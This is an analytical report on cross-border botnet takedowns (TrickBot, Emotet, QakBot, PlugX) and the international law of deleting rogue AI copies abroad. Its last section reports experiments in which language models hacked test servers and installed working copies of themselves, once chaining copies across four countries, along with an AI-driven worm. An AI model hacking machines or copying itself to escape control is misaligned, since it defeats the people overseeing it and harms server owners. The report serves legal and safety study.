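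Four unnamed US officials told Nakashima (2020, *Cyber Command has sought to disrupt the world's largest botnet*) that US Cyber Command, the part of the military that fights in computer networks, was behind the operation against the TrickBot botnet. The aim was to keep the botnet from interfering with the November presidential election. Cyber Command declined to comment. Chesney (2020), in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot*, thought this was the first publicly confirmed case of Cyber Command disrupting a non-state group outside an armed conflict.

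A New York Times report quoted by Election Law Blog describes Cyber Command hacking TrickBot's command servers, apparently without coordinating with Microsoft, which had asked an American court for permission to seize some of them. No court order or foreign government's consent for the hack has come to light. TrickBot may have been on one to three million devices at the time, but KrebsOnSecurity (2020) could not establish how many received the false settings.

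The effect was brief. Alex Holden, whose company had been watching the botnet, told KrebsOnSecurity that the criminals' ransomware business was almost back to normal within about a week. They still had data stolen from 2.7 million systems. Some of them were discussing whether to recover their losses by raising ransoms from about 10% of a victim's annual revenue to 100% or more. Chesney partly defends the operation, arguing that Cyber Command could repeat it and that every repair would take time and money the criminals could not spend on attacks.

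### Emotet, QakBot and PlugX

Emotet was malware that arrived by email and let other criminals install their own programs on the victim's computer. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers and replaced the malware stored there with a file of their own. Infected computers fetched the file during a routine update, and it cut their link to the criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that about 1.6 million computers appear to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, about 45,000 of them in the United States. The file left any other malware in place and, the department stressed, did not touch the owners' own information.

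Control of the servers also let German federal police uninstall Emotet from roughly one million remaining systems in a second stage on 25 April 2021. Europol told reporters that it had no part in this step, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) notes uncertainty over whether the German police had also removed the malware from computers in the United States.

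The Emotet takedown has the best record of cooperation among these cases. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight participating countries, including Ukraine, and the Justice Department adds Sweden. The FBI also alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds of compromised IP addresses at hosting companies there, but it did not use that alert to ask them to approve changes to infected home and office computers. Emotet reappeared in November 2021.

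The FBI led a similar operation in August 2023 against QakBot, which ransomware gangs used to get into company networks. It had identified over 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States. With help from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia, it redirected the botnet's traffic to servers it controlled and used them to instruct infected computers to download an uninstaller. The alleged leader lived in Moscow. When American prosecutors unsealed charges against him in 2025, they said he had carried on using other methods.

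PlugX, a spying tool used by Chinese hackers, had a built-in command to delete itself. French investigators worked out how to trigger it, and the FBI used their technique through the tool's command server, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The deletions, announced in January 2025, covered about 4,258 computers and networks, all in the United States. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over sixteen months, so these figures don't show what share of infected machines the FBI missed.

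Of the cases here, the French side of the PlugX operation came closest to seeking other countries' permission. Sekoia, the French security company that had taken over the server's address, let each country choose whether to have the machines on its networks cleaned. Offering countries this choice took more time and diplomacy than sending one command to every machine in the world, and some machines stayed infected because governments did not take up the offer. The FBI, acting under American warrants, deleted the malware only from machines in the United States.

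### Why it matters who holds the command server

Infected computers usually start the contact with their command server, every few minutes or hours, because home routers and company firewalls block most unsolicited incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.

Police who take over the server receive those calls. They can then change an infected computer by sending a reply that the malware will accept, without having to find the victim, break into the computer or even know which country it is in. The change still happens on a computer abroad, however, and the police still choose what to send.

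Takedowns work less well when the operator still has access to the servers. When Cyber Command used TrickBot's infrastructure against it, the criminals still had access and could send out corrected settings. TrickBot also had an emergency channel. The Dutch police had sole control of the Bredolab servers, and the suspect's attempts to retake the botnet failed.

When no such server exists, pursuers have worse options. They may find another shared dependency, such as a domain name written into the software, or try to corrupt the network from within. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins, survived several attempts to stop it, according to CyberScoop. Its infected machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. In 2014 the FBI and its partners broke it up by feeding the machines false lists of contacts and taking over the domains they used as a fallback.

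The remaining choice is to enter the machines one at a time. In 2021 the FBI did this to hundreds of email servers in the United States, using the hackers' back doors to get in and then deleting them. It needed an address and a working way into each server. Abroad, every entry would be a separate break-in on another state's territory, and a self-spreading clean-up program would only increase the number of break-ins. Pursuers could have to enter machines one at a time to remove rogue AI copies that took no instructions from a central server, unless the copies shared some other weak point, such as one payment account.

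### Rule 41 and the newer laws in Japan and Germany

American judges could once authorise searches mostly within their own court districts, which suited houses better than botnets. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches beyond the district in two situations:

- Someone has used technology to hide where the computer or data is.
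- The case concerns computer damage, and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

The second provision fits botnets. It refers only to American districts, so it gives no judge authority over a computer in Peru. The first provision is harder to confine to the United States, because investigators who don't know where a machine is can't rule out that it is abroad until they have begun the search.

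Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that explicitly covers action against foreign servers. Police, or the armed forces if the prime minister orders it in the gravest cases, may enter a server used for an attack and neutralise it. They normally need prior approval from a new independent commission, but in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must also consult Japan's foreign minister, which is a check on diplomatic damage but doesn't replace asking the other country. The power to neutralise servers was due to start by November 2026, and the last provisions, on monitoring communications, by late 2027.

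Germany is moving in the same direction. Its federal police have disabled criminal infrastructure several times a year since Emotet, partly because they cannot arrest the people behind it. All 20 people wanted in one recent operation were in Russia, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, a government bill from June 2026, would let two federal forces read, delete or alter data on a system from which an attack comes, without the owner's knowledge. If this would expose data on a private system, police could act only with a court order and only against an urgent danger, such as a threat to many people's computers. In an emergency a senior officer could issue the order alone, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days.

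The German bill's clause on altering data doesn't mention any country. The interior minister compared an attacking server to an unattended suitcase, which police deal with before finding out who owns it, according to heise online's *Permission for Hackback*. The comparison supports acting before the owner is known, but not acting abroad, since German police who find a suitcase in a French railway station have to call the French police. *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), by the Bundestag's research service, says that Germany must respect international law when the attacker, server and victim are in different states. It also reports a concern that attackers can lay false trails, so that a response hits someone uninvolved. The industry association Bitkom objected to the bill for the same reason. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of July 2026.

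### Operations and plans in 2026

The year's largest operation by number of devices took place in May, when Dutch police and the national cyber security centre took down 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million infected computers, phones, routers and cameras around the world. All 200 servers were in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026). The reports mention no change to the infected devices. Acting only on the servers avoids the Bredolab problem but, as with NetNut, leaves the software on the devices.

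American officials also used domestic legal powers against QScan and QTRouter, two systems that a Chinese company ran for China's intelligence service and army. Both systems relied on domain names written into their software, and a court authorised the seizure of those names in an action announced around the start of September. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects China to rebuild. After an American operation against a related botnet in December 2023, that botnet's sister network more than doubled in size.

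Other plans would go further. The Dutch government has proposed wider hacking powers for its intelligence agencies against countries it designates as foreign adversaries. In August the Trump administration announced in a memo that it would recruit private companies' hackers against cybercriminals, without saying how it would choose targets. Uren suggests Qilin, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, as an early target. If private hackers start entering servers in Russia, they will be doing more or less what the FSB accused Schuler of, with less government control over each step.

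### Objection, cooperation and silence

| Operation | Change on the machines | Machines reached | Who approved it | Known part of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorshkov and Ivanov, 2000 | Files copied | The two men's computers | A US judge, after the copying | Russia opened a criminal case |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Warning program added | Over 100,000 | Dutch authorities | Armenia arrested the suspect |
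| Retadup, 2019 | Malware deleted | Over 850,000 | A French prosecutor | The United States took down servers |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Settings replaced | Unknown | Apparently US officials only | None known |
| Emotet, 2021 | Link cut, then malware removed | Up to 1.6 million | Authorities where the servers were, and a US judge | Nine states took part |
| QakBot, 2023 | Malware removed | Up to 700,000 | A US judge | Six European states helped |
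| PlugX, 2025 | Malware deleted | About 4,258, all in the US | US judges | France supplied the technique |

The states that cooperated were mostly those with command servers or suspects on their territory, and they were asked because the operation needed their help. It needed nothing from the countries where most of the infected computers were, and there is little sign that anyone asked for their consent.

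Russia's criminal case over the Chelyabinsk operation is the only formal objection in these accounts. That operation was also the only one in which police entered suspects' own computers in another country to gather evidence against that country's citizens. The later operations mostly removed malware from victims' machines, which gives a government less reason to object. But most accounts of them come from the police, from companies that took part, or from reporters writing within days. Such accounts would seldom include a quiet diplomatic protest, so there may have been more objections.

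Silence is also weak evidence of consent because a government may never have learned that foreign police changed anything on machines in its territory. Even American specialists were unsure whether the Emotet removal covered the United States, so a ministry in Peru probably knew little about the Retadup operation. A government that does know may welcome the clean-up but reject the principle, or worry that it would look absurd defending a botnet. It may also want to carry out similar operations abroad itself. International lawyers disagree about when such acts infringe sovereignty and whether they could be lawful countermeasures, which gives a cautious ministry another reason not to take a position.

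Even if governments do accept these removals, that acceptance would cover little. In most of them, police deleted or disconnected a small program that the computer's owner did not want, and left the computer working. A rogue AI copy might run on a server rented by a paying customer, in a data centre whose owner had noticed nothing wrong. Stopping it from abroad could mean shutting down a machine that the local company considers part of its lawful business, and governments' silence over Retadup does not show that any of them would tolerate that.

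## When a cross-border takedown counts as an attack, in law and government statements

Governments have mostly stayed silent when foreign police deleted malware from machines on their territory, but a government might call it an attack if foreign police shut down a rogue AI copy on a server rented there. "Attack" could mean anything from a violation of computer-crime law to an armed attack, and most governments accept a right to respond with military force only to an armed attack.

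### What "attack" can mean

| Finding | Usual test | What the affected state may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Crime under local law | Somebody entered or altered a computer without permission | Prosecute, or request extradition |
| Breach of sovereignty | Disputed: entry alone, or entry that does harm or takes over a government function | Protest, claim reparation, take countermeasures |
| Prohibited intervention | Coercion on a matter the state is entitled to decide for itself | The same |
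| Use of force | Effects comparable to those of physical force | The same, and go to the UN Security Council |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | Defend itself, if necessary by military force |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as hacking back, that a state may take to make another state stop breaching international law. It must not involve force. Whatever the legal finding, governments can also retaliate in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, as the United States did when it expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions after Russia interfered in its 2016 election.

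The UN Charter forbids the use of force in Article 2(4) and preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack in Article 51. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the most serious uses of force are armed attacks. The American government disagrees and treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack, so it claims a right to respond with force to less serious acts than most states do.

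Lawyers who apply these rules to computer networks usually start from Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding restatement of the law that a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. The experts compared the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of physical force. This comparison works for an operation that wrecks machinery or injures people, but it is less helpful for one that paralyses a country's banks. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, found that only France had openly said a non-destructive operation could justify a forcible response. No state had yet invoked self-defence against a cyber operation. Schmitt was also the manual's general editor, so the article and the manual are not independent authorities.

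### Three ways to stop a copy

If a foreign officer logs in to a server rented under a false name and deletes a rogue AI copy running there, that is probably a crime under local law, as the FSB said of the FBI's entry into computers in Chelyabinsk. The server still works, so the damage is slight, but the Tallinn experts thought that a state can also breach sovereignty by taking over a function reserved for the local government, such as law enforcement. Their example was police who take control of a botnet's command servers abroad, without the local state's consent, to gather evidence. An intelligence agency might reply that it was protecting its own country, not enforcing the law. Deleting the copy would not normally be a prohibited intervention, since it doesn't coerce the government on any policy, and it falls far short of a use of force.

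Disabling a whole data centre is more serious, though how much more depends on what stops working and for how long. States that require some harm before they find a breach of sovereignty would probably find one if the machines needed repair. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, permanent loss of function can also count as force, even without physical damage. If a hospital used the data centre and patients died, the local government could plausibly call it an armed attack. A brief disconnection is harder to classify. Arimatsu and Schmitt expect that France would call repeated, temporary power cuts a breach of sovereignty even if they did no physical damage, while other states might not.

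A program that spreads through a country's networks, deleting copies as it finds them, could fall almost anywhere on the scale. It might enter thousands of machines and leave them all working, or it might crash the ones that run a port or a hospital. In 2017 Russia's NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world. Because the classification depends largely on effects, a state that releases such a program cannot be sure in advance how its act will be classified.

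### Whether entry alone breaches sovereignty

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people from the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could do so, because no rule of international law forbade it. The court also said that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

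Both sides of the argument about remote access can therefore cite the *Lotus* judgment. Opponents rely on the sentence about territory, which seems to cover an officer who deletes files abroad without leaving their own country. Supporters can reply that states are free to do what no rule forbids, and that no settled rule forbids a harmless entry over the Internet.

Britain took the second view in May 2018. Wright, then Attorney General, gave the speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* and became the first British minister to set out the country's position publicly. He accepted that the bans on force and intervention apply to computer networks, but not that a further rule forbids violating sovereignty there. A commentary on Just Security called this part of the speech groundbreaking. By 2021 no other state had adopted the view, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt. A later Attorney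 General built on Wright's speech in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, stressing that states also have lawful ways to respond to hostile operations in peacetime.

France's armed forces ministry took nearly the opposite view in 2019, holding that another state may breach French sovereignty by penetrating French systems without authorisation, or by producing effects on French territory through a network. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this "pure" sovereignty. Under "relative" sovereignty, which it attributes to the United States, Germany and New Zealand, an operation must also do some harm to count as a breach, such as physical damage or an equivalent loss of function.

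Opinio Juris counted only France, Iran and Switzerland as supporters of pure sovereignty before 2024. Switzerland is a doubtful case because its government said in a 2021 paper, quoted by Arimatsu and Schmitt, that the definition of a breach was still open to debate. The paper listed damage and lost functionality among the factors under discussion.

The African Union (2024) then adopted a common position close to the French one. The union holds that a state may not enter systems on another's territory without permission, however little harm the entry causes. Its Peace and Security Council approved the text unanimously on 29 January 2024, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*. Opinio Juris treats the position as the view of all 55 member states. The council acts for the whole union but has only 15 members, so individual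 governments may interpret the position differently.

In November 2024, the EU and its member states issued a joint declaration that treats respect for sovereignty as an obligation online. It had to suit both France and Germany, which disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Delegates at a UN working group cited the African and European papers as signs of progress, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*.

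If Wright was right, an officer who deletes one copy from a server abroad needs no justification in international law, though the deletion may still be a crime under local law. Under the French and African positions, the officer's government does need a justification. These disagreements are unlikely to be resolved soon, and in practice a pursuer has to consider the view of the country where the server is.

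### Consent and the cybercrime treaties

If the state where the server is located agrees to the deletion, the deletion doesn't infringe its sovereignty. A government can agree quietly or in advance, as some did when France offered to remove PlugX from their networks. It may also be able to agree to action in places it doesn't control, such as parts of Myanmar's Karen State. But the pursuer may do only what the government agreed to. A data centre's permission may keep the deletion from being a crime under local law, but a company cannot normally waive its government's rights.

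Article 32 of the Convention on Cybercrime, also called the Budapest Convention, makes a narrow exception. It lets police in one member state use their own computers to reach data stored in another if the data are public, or if someone with lawful authority to disclose them consents voluntarily. The article mentions accessing and receiving data but not deleting it. It is also unclear who could consent for a copy that rented its own server under an invented name. The committee that interprets the treaty doubts that service providers can usually consent for their customers. The article does not apply to servers in Russia, which never joined the convention.

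The UN Convention against Cybercrime would bring in more states. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and states can sign it until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office. It will enter into force only after 40 states ratify it. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, 96 states had signed and three had ratified, while the United States had done neither. The three include Azerbaijan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, and Vietnam, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

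Even in force, the treaty would not authorise a foreign takedown. Under Article 5, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, it does not entitle a state to carry out functions in another country that are reserved for that country's authorities. It has no counterpart to the Budapest exception. It does set up channels for requesting evidence and other help, and requests made through them might persuade a hesitant government to act. However, crimes such as illegal access require that somebody acted intentionally, so if no person controls an AI copy, investigators may have no offender to name.

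States are already considering an additional protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and the UN will hold a meeting on it in January 2027. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, and China's could make companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). China's clause might apply to bulletproof hosts. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before they accept new offences. None of the proposals that Anjum and Abdalla describe would let one state disable machines in another.

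### Countermeasures and the haven's duty

A pursuer without consent might claim that the haven broke the law first and that the takedown is a countermeasure. The *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission wrote to restate the customary rules, set the conditions:

- The target state must have breached an obligation it owes to the state taking the countermeasure.
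- The injured state must first ask it to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible.
- It must end when the breach ends.

The first condition is a problem because the copy's acts are not a state's acts unless a government was directing it. Otherwise, the pursuer would have to accuse the haven of breaching its own due diligence duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. This duty goes back to the International Court of Justice's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. The court held that the mines could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and that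 Albania should have warned the ships.

The British navy had returned three weeks later to sweep the mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The court rejected Britain's defence and held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. Lawyers who cite the case to hold a haven state responsible must also explain why a state pursuing a takedown may act much like Britain did. One answer is that the rules on countermeasures are now more developed and would let Britain argue its case differently.

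States also disagree about whether the duty applies online. Germany says it does, citing *Corfu Channel*, and Israel says it doesn't, because state practice is too thin. The Tallinn experts accepted the duty but required only feasible measures. A state that cannot stop the harm is therefore not in breach, and according to Arimatsu and Schmitt it need not accept foreign help. A state that doesn't know about the copy is not in breach either, so a pursuer would usually have to tell the state about the copy before accusing it of a breach.

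The remaining case is a haven that knows about the copy and could stop it but refuses. Even then, countermeasures must be proportionate to the harm already suffered, not to what is needed to end it, so a copy that has done little damage justifies only a mild response. A state also may not take countermeasures before a breach occurs. A small country that lacks skilled hackers might want a stronger ally to act for it, but states disagree on whether this is lawful. Estonia considers it lawful and France does not.

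### Self-defence when the haven is unwilling or unable

A government could also claim self-defence, as the United States did when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine argue that a state under attack from a non-state group may act against the group in another country, without that country's consent, if the local government won't or can't stop the group. Applied to an AI copy, the doctrine would cover havens that refuse to stop the copy as well as those that can't.

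The doctrine is controversial even for terrorism. The International Court of Justice seemed uncomfortable with self-defence against groups that lack a clear link to a state, both in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory and in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda. France has rejected the doctrine for cyber operations. Supporters can point out that the Security Council treated self-defence as available against al-Qaeda after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

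The bigger difficulty is that self-defence requires an armed attack. A copy that sabotaged a chemical plant and killed people might meet that test if lawyers accepted that software acting on nobody's behalf can carry out an armed attack. A copy that hid on a server, earned money and made more copies would not. Some governments would act against an imminent attack if they had no later good chance to stop it, but they would still need evidence that it was coming.

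### Why necessity fits a rogue AI copy best

Necessity lets a state break an obligation in an emergency even though the other state has done nothing wrong, so it can cover action against a copy that no government controls, in a country unable to stop it. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility sets strict conditions for invoking it, which the International Court of Justice has accepted as customary law. Suppose a copy on a server in another country is preparing to shut down Norway's electricity grid, and the local government has not answered Norway's messages.

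To plead necessity, a state must face a threat to an **essential interest**, meaning something fundamental to the state. The Netherlands lists electricity, water and banking as examples, in a statement reproduced in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*. Norway's grid would qualify. A rogue AI copy that only runs and pays for its hosting does not yet threaten a comparable interest.

**Grave and imminent peril.** Norway needs evidence that the danger is real, not just conceivable. According to Germany's position, it doesn't need to know who released the copy or how much damage it could do. A danger can be imminent long before the harm occurs if the harm is already certain. That may help a state that wants to delete a copy while it runs on one server, because the state's chances may be much worse once the copy runs on a thousand. But if experts disagree about whether the copy is dangerous, a general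 theory of AI risk would probably not be enough.

Norway may rely on necessity only if no lawful method would work, including slower or more expensive ones. It would have to consider asking for help from the host, its upstream provider, its payment processor, and other governments that could lawfully help. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state must accept such help. If several unlawful methods would work about equally well, Norway must choose the one that does the least harm to other states.

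**The takedown must not seriously harm another state's essential interests.** Deleting one copy would usually pass this test. Disabling a data centre that also served the other state's hospitals would probably fail, even if Norway stood to lose far more. Arimatsu and Schmitt interpret the article as ruling out any weighing of the two states' losses once an essential interest of the other state is seriously at risk.

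Norway's government has said that, in some circumstances, an injured state may disrupt a hostile cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if the disruption violates that country's sovereignty. France also leaves open invoking necessity, but only for peaceful measures.

Britain's bombing of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 is a useful precedent. The Liberian ship had run aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and was leaking oil that threatened the coast. When other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. It gave no legal justification, and no government protested. As with an AI copy, the danger did not come from any state's hostile act. The precedent is weaker for a server located in another country, because the ship was on the high seas.

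The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether necessity could ever justify force, so it might not cover serious damage to a data centre. The essay *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* criticises the experts' formulation of the rule, and Lahmann (2023), in *The plea of necessity in cyber emergencies*, discusses unresolved doctrinal questions. A state that successfully pleads necessity may also have to compensate the other state for its losses, which seems fair if a host's innocent customers lose their servers.

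### When the pursuer's country helped cause the danger

Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the emergency. The contribution must be substantial, but an omission can be enough. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's environmental necessity defense for abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of.

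This could exclude the state best placed to pursue a rogue AI copy. If the model escaped from an American company, the United States would probably have the best technical information and some of the most capable hackers. The escape of a private company's model is not automatically an act of the American government, but a haven could argue that the government had funded the company, approved the model's release or failed to require basic precautions. No court has decided how much government involvement would be too much. A clumsy earlier pursuit that caused the copies to scatter might also count.

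An uninvolved country could try to get around the bar by pleading necessity and asking the United States to carry out the operation. An ally would probably be allowed to help if necessity makes the act lawful, but if necessity only excuses the threatened state for an act that remains wrongful, the ally is responsible for its own part. Arimatsu and Schmitt find too little state practice to settle which view is right. They also warn that if allies are barred from helping, governments will be tempted to call incidents armed attacks, because collective self-defence is clearly lawful.

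### Responsibility for a pursuer that exceeds its instructions

If a police force tells an autonomous pursuer to delete rogue AI copies in one country, and it follows them into a second country and disables a bank's servers there, the police force's state is almost certainly responsible. Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for officials who act in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Software is not an official, but officials chose to use it as a tool, and it would be odd if they could escape responsibility by giving it more freedom.

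Pacholska reaches a similar conclusion about military AI. She argues that it may make individual responsibility harder to establish but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, notes that scholars have paid relatively little attention to state responsibility in this area.

The state might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its program did. According to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. The state's argument looks weak when the program chooses its own targets. A government that releases such software can foresee that it will sometimes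 choose wrongly, even if it cannot predict which bank will suffer. International law gives very little guidance on the harder question of how much care the state must take beforehand.

The justifications are also harder to use when the pursuing software is autonomous. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether such software can comply with the law on self-defence, countermeasures and necessity. Much of that law requires case-by-case judgement. Norway's lawyers might approve the deletion of one copy after considering whether the local government could help and what else the server supports. If the software reached a new country, it would have to assess both points again or stop.

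If a private company runs the pursuer, its government is responsible when the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. This could matter for the American plan to recruit private hackers. Responsibility is less certain when a contractor goes well beyond its assignment. If a company acts entirely on its own, its government is not responsible for the company's actions, but the company's staff could face prosecution abroad. The government might still be in breach of its due diligence duty if it knew about the operation and let it continue.

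A state responsible for a wrongful operation must stop it and repair the damage. If the state can no longer recall the program it sent in pursuit, it cannot fully stop the operation. It might then want to plead necessity for a second operation to remove that program, but it would have contributed to the emergency itself.

### How a government might react in a crisis

A government that discovers an intruder in its networks will probably not start by considering whether Article 25 applies. It may not know who is responsible, whether the intruder is deleting an AI copy or preparing sabotage, or how far the damage will spread. An attacker could also pretend to be pursuing an AI copy. The pursuing state can explain its actions, but a rival might not believe it, especially if the program has entered military systems.

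Politics can make a haven's reaction stronger or weaker than the takedown warrants. Its leaders might exaggerate a minor deletion because it embarrassed them, or because they wanted something in return for dropping the matter. They might also overlook a serious breach if they also feared the AI, much as no government objected when Britain bombed the wrecked oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*. France says that how it responds to a cyberattack is a discretionary political decision.

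Official statements are a poor guide to how governments would react to a cross-border takedown. CCDCOE quotes the positions of seven European states and Japan on necessity, and none of the quoted passages mentions AI. It does not quote Russia, Myanmar or Cambodia, whose reactions might matter more. Governments also write these position papers in calm periods, usually with an attack by another state in mind, and the papers do not commit them to restraint.

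If a haven adopted the American view of self-defence, any damage to a data centre that amounted to force would also count as an armed attack. The haven could then claim a right to respond with force, even if the pursuer's lawyers had concluded that necessity justified the operation.

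## How far AI systems can copy themselves, in experiments and incidents

The law on deleting rogue AI copies abroad matters only if AI systems can get copies onto foreign machines and keep them running. An AI model consists mainly of its weights (also called parameters), the numbers it acquires in training. To copy itself, a model has to transfer its weights to another computer with enough memory, install the software that runs them and start the new copy. It does this through a harness, a program that lets it issue commands. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which most servers lack.

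Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, so one of those models would have to steal its own weights before it could run a copy elsewhere.

### RepliBench and the separate steps

In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-copying into four parts: obtaining resources, extracting weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and persisting there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

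That score overstates the model's reliability, because the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. If its chance of success per attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which passes 50% when p is only about 7%. The tests also scored each step separately. A model with a 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four in a row about once in 16 tries.

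The institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In another team's 2025 test, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the team had given it direct access to the target machine. Nobody had yet shown a model breaking into a machine and then copying itself there.

### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had models attempt the whole sequence in May 2026. They told each model to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model on it, then left it to work alone. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered questions. Some models refused in many runs, and the success rates below exclude those runs.

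| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

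Only the Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install another model on a server it has broken into, not whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

Still, the improvement within each family is striking. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 only nine months later. Air and colleagues also point out that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, matched GPT-5.4. That tie means less, because the two models used different harnesses and had so few runs that either true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

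Copying was often harder than hacking. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 30 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced only nine working copies. Many of the failures occurred when it handed the copying to a second agent.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could attack another server. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second server and 6% at the third, again without refusals. Each stage began from a saved copy of an earlier success. With only one attempt per stage, all three stages would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

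Qwen3.6-27B completed one unbroken chain of copies. After a single prompt, it copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. One demonstration doesn't establish a success rate, but it put working copies in four countries, and a court in any one of them could have reached only the copy on its own territory.

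The targets were deliberately weak. Each had one easy flaw, none of the usual defences, and a stored password that gave access to the whole machine, which real web applications rarely have. The model also had the target's name in advance. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the real Internet would probably be finding servers with both suitable GPUs and an exploitable flaw, but they did not test this. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI going out of control on its own.

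### A worm on a simulated company network

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed list of attacks, so owners can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

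On average, the worm found the flaws in 31.3 of the 33 machines, took control of 23.1 (70%) and installed itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper's figure of 73.8% for machines taken over is apparently a share of the 31.3. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

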